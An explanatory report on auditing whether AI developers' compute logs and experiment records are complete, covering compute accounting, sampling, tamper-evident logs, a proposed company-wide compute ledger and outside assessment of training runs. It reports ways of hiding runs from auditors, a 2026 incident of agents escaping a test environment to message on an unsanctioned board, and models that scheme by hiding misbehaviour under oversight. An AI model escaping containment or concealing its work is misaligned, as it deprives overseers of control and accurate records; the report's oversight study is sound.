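# Auditing the completeness of AI developers' compute and experiment records

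## What it means for a developer's records to be complete

Auditing the completeness of an AI developer's records means checking whether they include every job the developer ran on its AI chips. Companies that build the largest AI models operate many thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and use them simultaneously to train new models, try ideas on small models, test finished models and answer customers' requests. An outside auditor usually starts with a list of jobs supplied by the company. The auditor can investigate any entry to see whether the job took place as described, but checking entries will not reveal a job that was left off the list, however many the auditor checks.

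Financial auditors have long dealt with the same difficulty, and their methods carry over fairly well to AI developers' records. Work on auditing AI records is newer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a survey of the field, lists verifying compute workloads as an open problem, and much of the writing on the subject consists of proposals.

### Runs and the records of them

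A run is one job on AI hardware, such as training a model, testing an idea on a small model, or evaluating a model. Compute is the calculation the chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or in chip time, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour.

Runs leave two kinds of record. A compute log is the machine record of which job used which chips, and for how long. An experiment record is the researchers' own account of a run: its purpose, code, data, settings and results. A job can have a complete compute log but an incomplete experiment record. For example, the log might show that the job used 512 GPUs for nine hours, while nobody wrote down what it was for.

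### Who needs to know that nothing is missing

A regulator may have to apply a compute threshold, such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Suppose a developer shows the regulator a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP but leaves out a later stage that added 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Every entry the regulator sees is accurate, but the model's total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds the threshold.

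The parties to a pause have a harder problem because they must verify a negative claim, that nobody has trained the models they all promised not to train. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule meant to slow AI development has this problem, because a developer can evade it by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. This includes rules that never mention compute. If a company must wait before using a new model internally, for example, the auditor has to verify that no internal job is running that model. Lifland proposes regular, audited reports of how a company divides its compute among uses, but has only medium confidence in the whole argument. The argument applies more strongly to developers who are trying to evade a rule than to those who are merely careless.

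Incomplete records can also mislead readers of reported results. Suppose a safety test has a 5% chance of coming out well by luck, and a developer runs it twenty times. The chance of at least one lucky result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the developer publishes that result and omits the other nineteen, the published figure is accurate but almost worthless as evidence of safety.

Most research on verification is more useful to the regulator and the parties to a pause than to this reader. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, covers only compute use on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Baker and colleagues chose this limit because it is hard to tell a small violation from statistical noise with methods that rely on sampling and approximation. An unreported evaluation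 may need only a handful of chips for an afternoon, which is far below that scale.

### Accuracy, completeness and the direction of a test

A developer's records are complete if they include every run that took place, and accurate if the entry for each listed run is true. Accountants draw the same distinction in slightly different terms. *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, separates "existence or occurrence", meaning that recorded transactions really happened, from "completeness", meaning that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) also lists accuracy separately, meaning that the amounts and other data are right. For AI records it is simpler to combine occurrence and accuracy, since an entry for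 a run that never happened is entirely false.

The two properties call for tests that go in opposite directions. To test whether an entry is true, the auditor goes from the record to its source, for example from a sale in the ledger to the order and the payment. To test whether entries are missing, the auditor starts from an independent source and looks for each item in the record. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the companion standard on audit sampling, states that sampling the recorded items cannot detect the omitted ones, so the auditor has to draw from a source that includes them. In the standard's examples, an auditor looking for purchases that the company never booked as debts can sample the cash it paid out afterwards, and one looking for unrecorded sales can sample shipping documents, which exist for goods that left the warehouse whether or not anyone entered the sale.

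Even working auditors sometimes test completeness from the wrong starting point. When ACCA reviewed the work of audit firms, a common deficiency was that firms had picked their sales samples from ledger reports when they should have started from sales orders or till rolls.

To test the accuracy of an AI developer's records, an auditor picks a listed run and requests the code, the saved model and perhaps a partial repeat of the calculation. The completeness test starts with a cloud provider's invoice, a power meter, a model file on a disk or a published result, and the auditor looks for the entry that accounts for it. The starting point matters because, as a general PCAOB principle, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it alone. When auditors rely on information that the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness,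 or test the company's controls over both.

An auditor can test whether the experiment records are complete by looking in them for each job in the compute log. This test is only as good as the log, which the company itself produced. If an engineer can start a job without going through the software that writes the log, or can delete lines afterwards, the auditor needs a more independent source.

An inaccurate label can also make a list of runs incomplete. Suppose a developer labels a training run as inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. The full log is still complete because it includes the run, but a regulator who asks for all training runs will receive a list with one missing. An auditor who wants every run of a certain kind therefore has to check some of the entries labeled as other kinds.

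### Compute accounting

Auditors can check sales records against shipping documents. It is less clear what they could check records of AI runs against, since they want a source that includes every run, even those somebody tried to hide. The usual answer is the chips themselves, because every run uses chip time and a given set of chips has a limited number of hours available in a fortnight. Baker and colleagues considered basing their checks on other resources, such as electricity, data or algorithms, but preferred chips because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track easily.

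The resulting method is called compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe three steps. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks that the registry is correct, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that a developer who can prove what all of its chips were doing has also proved what they were not doing. In their version, a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip would issue receipts for the work done and confirm when the chip had been idle or offline. They call these mechanisms rough sketches, and nobody had built the hardware when they wrote.

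As an equation:

capacity = declared workloads + verified idle time + unexplained compute

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the period. The auditor subtracts declared workloads and idle time from capacity, and the remainder is unexplained compute.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 GPUs and the audit covers 14 days. Fourteen days are 336 hours, so capacity is 33.6 million GPU-hours. The developer declares runs that used 31.0 million GPU-hours, and the auditor confirms that another 2.0 million were idle. That leaves 0.6 million unexplained, which is just under 2% of capacity. About 1,800 GPUs running continuously for the 14 days would use that much.

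To compare this with a legal threshold, the auditor has to convert hours into operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of how much compute cloud providers supply to each customer, gives the standard formula: peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 40% performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that assumed rate, 0.6 million GPU-hours come to about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, under a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

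This apparently reassuring result depends heavily on the other terms of the equation. Each row below changes only one thing in the example, to show what happens when a term is wrong.

| Situation | GPU-hours available for unlisted runs | FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ per second |
|---|---|---|
| The example as it stands | 0.60 million | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| The idle time is only the developer's claim | up to 2.60 million | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
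| 5% of the declared hours really went to something else | 2.15 million | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| The developer has 5,000 further chips that the auditor does not know about | 2.28 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The row on declared hours shows why accuracy matters even to an auditor who cares only about missing runs. A developer can hide a run by overstating the hours of other runs, so that the total still matches capacity. The total also matches in the row on further chips, because those chips were never counted in the capacity.

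Uncertainty about utilisation can matter more than any of these. Suppose the auditor has no reliable timing for each job and has to infer the declared hours from the declared operations, assuming each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. If the GPUs actually achieve 5 × 10¹⁴, the declared work takes 24.8 million GPU-hours instead of 31.0 million. The remaining 6.2 million hours are enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a moderate error about efficiency could hide a run above the EU threshold within a single fortnight.

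Baker and colleagues recommend that verifiers protect themselves by assuming a high utilisation from the start. They acknowledge that an honest developer with less efficient code will then seem to have spare capacity that it cannot explain. They suggest that verifiers assume the best utilisation achievable in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and help the developer to reach it. They note that about 50% of the theoretical maximum is already common for training.

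The length of the period also matters. A gap of 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP is small compared with the threshold, but if it recurs every fortnight, the total reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 weeks. An auditor who looks at each period separately and accepts each gap could miss a training run spread across half a year, so auditors have to carry unexplained compute over from one period to the next.

How much unexplained compute is tolerable depends on the reader's purpose. The regulator with a 10²⁵ threshold may accept 0.6 million GPU-hours in one fortnight. For someone checking a ban on research experiments, that is a very large amount, enough for 600 experiments of 1,000 GPU-hours each. The equation is almost no help to a reader worried about unreported test results.

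Compute accounting is still largely a plan. Scher and Thiergart surveyed verification approaches, including compute accounting, and judged that the vast majority would need years of research before anyone could use them. But they thought physical inspection of data centres could often replace the missing technology.

### How much a sample can catch

No auditor will examine 33.6 million GPU-hours one at a time, so most of the checking will rest on samples. If a share f of the items is affected by some fault and the auditor draws s items at random, the chance of catching at least one affected item is

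1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If a fraction f of items is affected, each draw misses with probability 1 − f. All s draws miss with probability (1 − f)ˢ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − f)ˢ. This formula is for independent draws. If the auditor never draws the same item twice, the true chance is slightly higher. With 1% of items affected, 100 draws have a 63% chance of finding one, and about 300 draws have a 95% chance.

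The formula can support a completeness test if the auditor samples from the full inventory. In the example, the auditor could pick a chip and an hour at random and ask which entry covers that chip-hour. Unexplained hours make up about 1.8% of capacity, so 167 such draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the auditor drew from the list of declared runs instead, unlisted runs could not be selected, so f would be 0 and the formula would give a zero chance of finding one for any sample size. The PCAOB has a similar general requirement that every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected.

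Even a well-designed sample is likely to miss small runs. A job on eight GPUs for ten hours uses 80 of 33.6 million GPU-hours, so the auditor would need about 1.26 million draws for a 95% chance of hitting it. That may not matter to a regulator with a high threshold, but it rules out random sampling of chip-hours for finding a suppressed evaluation.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a fault when examining an item that has one. The PCAOB treats failure to recognise a fault as a separate kind of risk, which remains even when the auditor examines every item. For example, an hour used by a hidden training run may have a plausible entry under another job's name, so that an auditor who samples that hour accepts the entry.

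### Compute in view and compute out of view

Lifland separates two questions that a compute auditor has to answer: whether the developer is using the compute the auditor can see in the way it claims, and whether it is also using compute the auditor cannot see. A developer can defeat the audit by passing off a forbidden job as a permitted one on monitored chips, or by moving the job to unmonitored chips.

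Baker and colleagues divide the problem more finely. For data centres that a verifier knows about, they want to establish that the declared runs took place as described and that no large undeclared runs took place alongside them. They treat undeclared hardware as a separate problem. They note that it could be at a separate site or in a part of a known data centre that the developer did not declare, so an inspector who has visited a data centre may not have seen every chip in it.

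Strength on one question does not make up for weakness on the other. Someone who wants to hide a run will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the audit is about as strong as its weakest part. If an auditor would catch 90% of the runs hidden on known chips but only 20% of those on undeclared ones, the figure that matters is 20%. This rule is approximate because a developer could also split the work between known and hidden chips so that neither amount looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin for this, for example by setting the limit for each check at half of the overall limit.

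The equation and the sampling formula mostly address Lifland's question about compute in view. Both start from an inventory of chips and can show that those chips have more hours than the records explain. The 5,000 further chips in the example are not in the inventory, so no sample drawn from it would include them. They would add 1.68 million GPU-hours in a fortnight, nearly three times the unexplained compute on the known chips. To find them, the auditor needs evidence of who sold the hardware, who supplies its power, and who has worked on it.

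## Internal logs and the proposed company-wide compute ledger

For chips in the inventory, an auditor can start with the company's own computer systems. A run usually leaves traces in several of them, because even a researcher who never writes up an experiment has to request chips, save files and use part of a team's budget.

| Trace | What it records | How a run can be missing from it |
|---|---|---|
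| Job scheduler (software that assigns chips to jobs) | Job number, account, chips used, start and end times | Someone starts the job on a machine outside the scheduler's control |
| Experiment tracker (software where researchers log their work) | Purpose, settings, results | The researcher never switches tracking on |
| Checkpoints (copies of a model that a training job saves as it goes) | The state of the model at each save, and the time | The job saves nothing, or someone deletes the files |
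| Code history | Each saved version of the code, with author and date | The researcher runs code without saving it to the shared history |
| Billing | Chip time charged to a team or paid to a supplier | One bill covers many jobs, or teams use the company's own chips free of charge |

To compare these systems, the auditor matches entries on shared details, such as job number, account name, file path or time of activity, then follows up on entries that have no match. Most will have ordinary explanations. For example, a job may have crashed after two minutes, before the tracker recorded anything.

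Comparing two internal records is a better test of completeness when the systems behind them collect their data separately. If a company calculates its internal bills from the scheduler's log, a job missing from the log will also be missing from the bill, so a perfect match between the two isn't evidence that the log is complete. Checkpoints are better evidence because the training job writes them straight to storage, even if the scheduler has no entry for the job.

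### A checkpoint with no experiment record

Suppose an auditor searches the company's storage and finds a folder of ten checkpoints with no matching entry in the experiment tracker. The files are enough for a fair estimate of the run that produced them. Each contains 14 gigabytes of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and at two bytes per weight that makes a model of 7 billion weights. A settings file in the folder gives 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per training step, and the last checkpoint is from step 50,000, so the model trained on 100 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which gives

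6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU, this comes to about 2,900 GPU-hours. The job saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, and the first and last saves are ten and a quarter hours apart, so the whole run took about 11.4 hours. The auditor should therefore look in the scheduler's log for a job that ran on about 256 GPUs for a little over eleven hours.

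If the log has a job that matches the files, the gap is only in the experiment record, and the auditor can ask the job's owner what the run was for. If the log shows only four of the expected eleven hours, the other seven may be under a different job number, since engineers often restart runs that crash. If nothing in the log fits, the files may be a copy of a model trained elsewhere, such as an open model, which the auditor can check by comparing the weights with published ones. If none match, the most likely explanation is that a job ran outside the scheduler's control. This would matter more than the one missing run, because other jobs could have run the same way.

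An auditor can also use two incomplete lists to estimate roughly how many runs are on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose the storage search finds 400 training runs, the tracker lists 900, and 360 are on both lists. The tracker then includes 90% of the runs found in storage. If it also includes 90% of all training runs, there were 1,000 in total. The two lists together contain 940, so about 60 are on neither.

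This estimate assumes that a run missing from one list is no more likely than other runs to be missing from the other. That may be roughly true when researchers are careless, but someone hiding a run would delete the files and avoid the tracker, so the estimate would be too low. The method is also of little use for evaluations, which rarely produce checkpoints.

### Logs that nobody can quietly change

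These comparisons fail if an employee can edit the logs afterwards. An append-only log is one where the software can add entries but cannot change or remove them, and a hash chain lets an outsider check that nobody has broken this rule. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data produces a completely different string. In a chained log, the program computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

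hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000 entries, hash 500 changes and so does every hash after it. That person could recompute all of them, so the auditor needs a recent hash stored where the company cannot alter it. If the company sends the auditor its latest hash every night, rewriting an older entry will produce hashes that don't match the auditor's. Someone could still edit entries made since the last hash was sent without creating a mismatch.

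A hash chain does not reveal runs that were never logged, because the hashes are still correct when a job bypasses the logging software. An auditor who finds the chain intact learns only that the log matches the one the company had at each deposit.

The tamper-proof processors that Petrie and colleagues sketched would move the recording closer to the chip. Each would sign receipts for the work done, so an auditor could verify where they came from. If the processor also numbered its receipts, an auditor with receipts 1,041 and 1,043 would know someone had withheld 1,042. But a chip without such a processor issues no receipts, and a job the processor fails to register leaves no gap in the numbering. Receipts are therefore evidence of completeness only for chips the auditor knows about, and only to the extent that the processor measures what those chips do.

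### A database of every GPU-hour

Schedulers and trackers exist to make engineers' work easier. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company build a single database that accounts for all the compute it uses, so that an outsider can audit it. They want to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research and development (R&D), the work that makes models more capable. The database would support verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), the regular, audited reports that Lifland also proposes.

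Every ledger entry would include the GPU-hours used, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields would depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | User | Model and data | Transcript | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | None | Jobs and agents that the job started, and the agent that started the job |
| Inference for customers | Customer's key or login | Model and tokens | Yes, except under zero data retention | Whether it feeds into training |
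| Internal inference | Internal key | Model and tokens | Yes, except under zero data retention | Whether it feeds into training, and the AI R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model and tokens | Yes, unless the input is under zero data retention | The work it monitors |

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, one R&D entry names an employee as the owner and lists 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, along with a training script and a dataset. An auditor could use these details to find the code and judge whether it would plausibly need that many hours. A false label would be harder to spot for inference under zero data retention, where the provider does not keep the text that a customer sends or receives, because the auditor would have only a key, a model and a number of tokens.

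A company could instead count only certain activities, but then someone has to decide which ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats that choice as one of the main difficulties in writing such standards, because companies may game the rules, and badly chosen rules can discourage work on managing risks. Dean and Larsen's approach is to log everything and sort it afterwards. This is clearly better for completeness, because an engineer who has to log every job can't justify leaving one out by deciding that it didn't count.

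### Jobs that AI agents start

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. At an AI company, those tools may include the job scheduler. If an agent works under a researcher's account, the scheduler's log will list the agent's jobs as the researcher's, even though the researcher may not know about them. One instruction can lead to dozens of runs, and the agent's own notes may be the only record of what each run was for.

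Dean and Larsen deal with this by linking entries in both directions. The entry for an R&D job points to the agent that started it, and the entry for the agent's own inference points to the R&D jobs it launched. If an agent's entry lists 43 jobs but only 40 R&D entries name that agent as their starter, the auditor has three jobs to look for. These may have failed to start, been recorded with the wrong starter, or been left out of the database. The auditor can also follow the links back to trace most jobs to the person who gave the original instruction.

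The links cannot help with work that bypasses the logging system, and agents may bypass it without anyone at the company intending it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal risks of slowing AI development, describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. An honest company could therefore sign a false statement that its database was complete if its staff did not know what its agents had done.

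### From entries to percentages

To turn the database into a report, the company first has to add up hours on different chips. Dean and Larsen suggest a common unit such as the "H100-equivalent", which counts each chip as some number of Nvidia's H100s. The choice of ratio can change the result a good deal. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s and 40,000 newer chips, and capabilities R&D uses 30,000 of the newer chips and no H100s. If every chip counts equally, capabilities R&D has 30% of the compute. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, the share is 60,000 out of 140,000, or about 43%, and at two and a half it is about 47%. No single ratio is right for every job, since a newer chip may be three times as fast at one kind of calculation and only twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation.

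AI classifiers and people would then sort workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities compute. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also helps safety. This includes experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from the compute it labels "non-capabilities".

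That condition is demanding. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, argued that a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most research is a mixture and the company knows far more than the regulator. It proposed instead that companies devote a minimum share of compute to safety research, perhaps starting at 5% and rising to 25%, and publish the code and outputs, with limited exceptions. An auditor could then check whether each logged job in that share led to a publication, without having to judge what the research was good for. However, companies might keep their best code out of these experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

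The last estimate is of idle compute, meaning chips that are switched off or not in use. Dean and Larsen include downtime, new racks that have not started work, and spare chips kept ready in case others fail. This may be the number in the report that an auditor has to treat most carefully, because the database has no entry for either an idle chip or a chip doing unlogged work, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If the company calculates idle time by subtracting logged hours from capacity, every unlogged run is counted as idle time and the total always matches capacity. The company therefore has to measure idle time separately, for instance from activity counters on the chips.

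The table below applies the shares in Dean and Larsen's example disclosure to a company with 100,000 identical GPUs, which has 33.6 million GPU-hours available over two weeks.

| Use | Share | GPU-hours per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 21.5 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.4 million |
| Serving customers, where the outputs feed back into training | 2% | 0.7 million |
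| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 1.3 million |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 1.3 million |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 million |

Dean and Larsen's headline figure for capabilities in this example is 66%, which matches the 64% plus the 2% of customer inference that feeds back into training. The shares add up to 100%, so there is no line for unexplained compute. A reader concerned about missing runs would have to check a separate part of the report, where the company discusses discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

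### Disclosure and audit

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would include the shares and the chip ratios, an explanation of how the company and the auditor arrived at these numbers, an analysis of possible mistakes, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random and weighted by the compute they used.

This sample would be fairly good at catching large mislabelled projects. Suppose that 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category went to capabilities work. If the draws are independent, 30 of them have about a 96% chance of including some of it. At 2%, the chance falls to about 45%, but it rises to about 97% over six fortnights if the mislabelling continues. Detection also assumes that readers can recognise a capabilities project from the company's description of it. The sample cannot include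 runs missing from the database or capabilities work that the company has labelled as serving customers.

In the final step of the proposal, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Auditors with limited time might follow AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, which suggests that inspectors triage the jobs using the most compute and check what they are for. This tests labels efficiently, because a few very large jobs may account for most of the hours, but it is a poor way to find missing runs. The auditor would do better to look for those by sampling chip-hours at random and using independent measurements to show whether the chips were busy.

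Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosure through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety framework that developers publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect that a chief executive and board who were liable for the figures would work hard to check them internally. This seems plausible, and it may be the scheme's most useful protection against ordinary carelessness. It would do less to stop executives who are willing to lie or a group of employees who hide work from the leadership, both of which Dean and Larsen list as remaining risks.

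In November 2026 VCAD was a proposal, and the shares in the example are not from a real company. The leading developers had discussed the related idea of letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Holland & Knight describe this as the first step in the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September. Such evaluators could check a compute database, but a company can admit them without building one.

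### How large an error could remain

Dean and Larsen do not think their baseline method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They expect significant adversarial pressure, because a company that has to hold back its research while rivals watch for any advantage has a strong motive to evade the rules. Their diagram of the process marks seven points of attack. Five are between the chips and the database, where a run can go unrecorded or get a false entry, and two are between the database and the published report.

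Dean and Larsen are especially worried about computing done outside the company and capabilities work under a non-capabilities label. Both can happen without an outright lie. A company may buy a finished product from a supplier who did the computing, or a team may describe a mixed project in the most favourable terms. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company does neither. That would help somewhat, since executives find it easier to tolerate an ambiguous practice than to sign a denial of it.

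They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and its practical meaning depends heavily on what the 6% is a share of. The table shows three possible readings for the company with 100,000 GPUs, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The last row uses a 15% cap on capabilities compute, which is the cap Larsen and Dean (2026) use for their main estimate in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

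| If the 6% is a share of | GPU-hours per fortnight | FLOP per fortnight | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | 2.0 million | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | about 48 days |
| Capabilities R&D, at 64% of compute | 1.3 million | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | about 75 days |
| Capabilities R&D, at a cap of 15% | 0.3 million | 4.4 × 10²³ | about 320 days |

If the 6% error is a share of all compute, a company could hide a seven-week training run above the EU threshold within it. That error would be too large for an auditor enforcing a ban on such runs.

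The same error looks more tolerable for Dean and Larsen's purpose. A company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows but still far below the 66% in the example without pacing. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The case for such a ledger does not depend much on the one-year estimate, but the acceptable error does, because the cap has to leave room for whatever the audit misses.

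### Rules that would depend on the ledger

Lifland argues that proposals for slowing AI development need VCAD even when they require safeguards and set no limit on compute. A company that hasn't met a safeguard requirement would usually have to stop something, such as all training runs above a certain size. Enforcing this requires verifying that no such run is under way in any of the company's data centres. The company could also apply the safeguard on monitored chips but not on hidden ones. Lifland makes an exception for very extreme measures, such as shutting off the GPUs altogether.

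He also thinks that rules should slow research as well as large training runs. If a company delays its training runs but keeps improving its algorithms, it builds up a stock of unused improvements, which he calls a software overhang. Progress could then come in a burst once a regulator approves the next run, or another country could steal the improvements in the meantime. If he is right, the records have to cover small experiments too, and these are much easier to leave out than a training run on thousands of chips. Lifland considers publishing the figures less essential than the audit.

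The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block companies from using their newest models internally than limit their research compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) reply that a compute cap is about as good or slightly better. They think combining the two would be best if politics were no obstacle, since the cap would slow research immediately and the restriction on new models would have more effect in the long run. They say they may well change their minds.

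Like the other policy, a ban on internal use depends on a full account of compute. Lifland adds that the auditor would have to separate internal from external work and check that research done by the version sold to customers does not get back to the company. The model and user fields in Dean and Larsen's database would serve this purpose. An auditor could search for every internal entry that names a restricted model, but could not find jobs that nobody entered.

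Other policies would apply only once AI systems do much of the research themselves. IFP, a US think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks, and incentives for companies that cross one to move resources to other uses. Even a rule like this would be easier to enforce if the ledger already existed, because the auditor could compare entries with earlier fortnights and would notice if a large category of work suddenly shrank.

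The most detailed objection concerns the law. *How to pace the US frontier* claimed that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with essentially no further preparation. A reader replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project post that no existing statute explicitly covers compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, so the government would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act. The commenter said the Supreme Court had recently read the emergency powers act narrowly, in a case about tariffs. The commenter also said that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would invite a legal challenge. The commenter estimated that a new statute and its detailed rules would take four to six years, whereas under the AI Futures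 Project's own model, AI would fully automate coding by June 2028.

Other commenters answered that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, and that presidents often act first and argue about their authority later. A more useful reply accepted the objection about federal law but pointed to existing legal duties. For example, listed companies must report material cyber incidents within four business days, and SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of AI. This commenter wanted supporters to draft a bill immediately, to have ready when the next incident creates political momentum.

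These are claims in a comment thread and no substitute for legal advice. If the objection is right, it is a serious problem for a compulsory cap but a smaller one for the ledger, because a company can build the database and publish a disclosure voluntarily, and can put the disclosure in its SB 53 framework, as Dean and Larsen suggest. However, a company can also abandon a voluntary practice, and would be most tempted to do so when the figures became embarrassing.

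Holland & Knight warn that US antitrust law may treat a pact among companies to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing statutory protections cover such a pact only partly. The risk they describe comes from coordination, so a company that sets its own cap and publishes audited figures is legally safer than one that negotiates the cap with its rivals. This favours a ledger that each company can adopt alone. Larsen and Dean hope that credible disclosures would let rivals and the public trust a company that says it is slowing down.

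### Outside assessment of training runs

Even a complete ledger of GPU-hours could leave an auditor with little idea of what happened during an important training run. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine the later stages of training that lead up to the release of a frontier model. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding intentions or capabilities from the developer. It says it intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in whether others accept this argument.

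Apollo argues that testing only the finished model can miss scheming. A scheming model escapes detection if it avoids visible misbehaviour while the developer has effective oversight and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. Both conditions are necessary. Apollo is very uncertain but thinks an earlier checkpoint is likely to be easier to catch, because the bad tendency may appear during training and then disappear from view before the end. It thinks outsiders should do this testing because developers have little commercial reason to search for a problem that customers cannot see, and because nobody else can easily verify a developer's assurance.

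Evaluators could test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data, or review the developer's decisions during training. As a first step, Apollo thinks developers should immediately try running an outside evaluator's tests on their own checkpoints and returning the outputs. The developer would still choose which checkpoints to test. If it saved 200 and tested 20, the evaluator would need the full list from storage to know whether the 20 were a fair selection.

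The review of decisions is the most relevant to experiment records. During training, developers often notice something wrong, go back to an earlier checkpoint, change the data or the scoring, and continue from there. Each correction may be reasonable, but if a developer repeatedly sees alarming reasoning and trains on more pleasant examples until it stops appearing, the model may have merely stopped showing signs of the problem. Apollo proposes that developers log what they observed and did at each of these points and share the log, possibly redacted, with outside reviewers. It adds that developers have an incentive to understate how much they corrected.

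A compute ledger could help reviewers check a developer's internal log. Every abandoned branch of a training run used GPU-hours, so each should have its own R&D entry in the ledger. If the ledger shows fourteen restarts from earlier checkpoints and the log has explanations for only nine, the reviewer can ask about the other five. Some will be due to hardware failures rather than the developer's decisions, and the scheduler's error messages should confirm that.

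Training-run assessments would cover much less than the ledger. They examine the training that leads to a particular release, so they would miss research experiments, models the company never releases, and runs unrelated to the model under review. Access is also difficult because training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data from between two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently. It expects little delay to releases, because evaluators could work while training continues. This timing would also let auditors ask about an abandoned branch while the files still exist and the engineers remember why they dropped it.

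## What published and legally required documentation shows

Most outsiders never see a developer's scheduler or storage, so they depend on what the developer publishes. Regulators can also ask for documents that the law requires the developer to keep. Almost all of these published and required documents describe a single model, usually one the company sells. Runs that led to no product therefore tend to be missing, even if the developer has broken no rule.

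### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed documentation duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents, including training compute, training time and energy consumption. The Commission's *General FAQ* puts the rough lower limit for a general-purpose model at 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will reach that level.

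The EU AI Act's documentation duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. This includes a model used only inside the company if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others or if it affects people's rights. Small models trained to test an idea would normally not be covered, nor would most abandoned runs. The Act requires a description of the training behind each covered model, but not a list of everything else the company ran in the same months.

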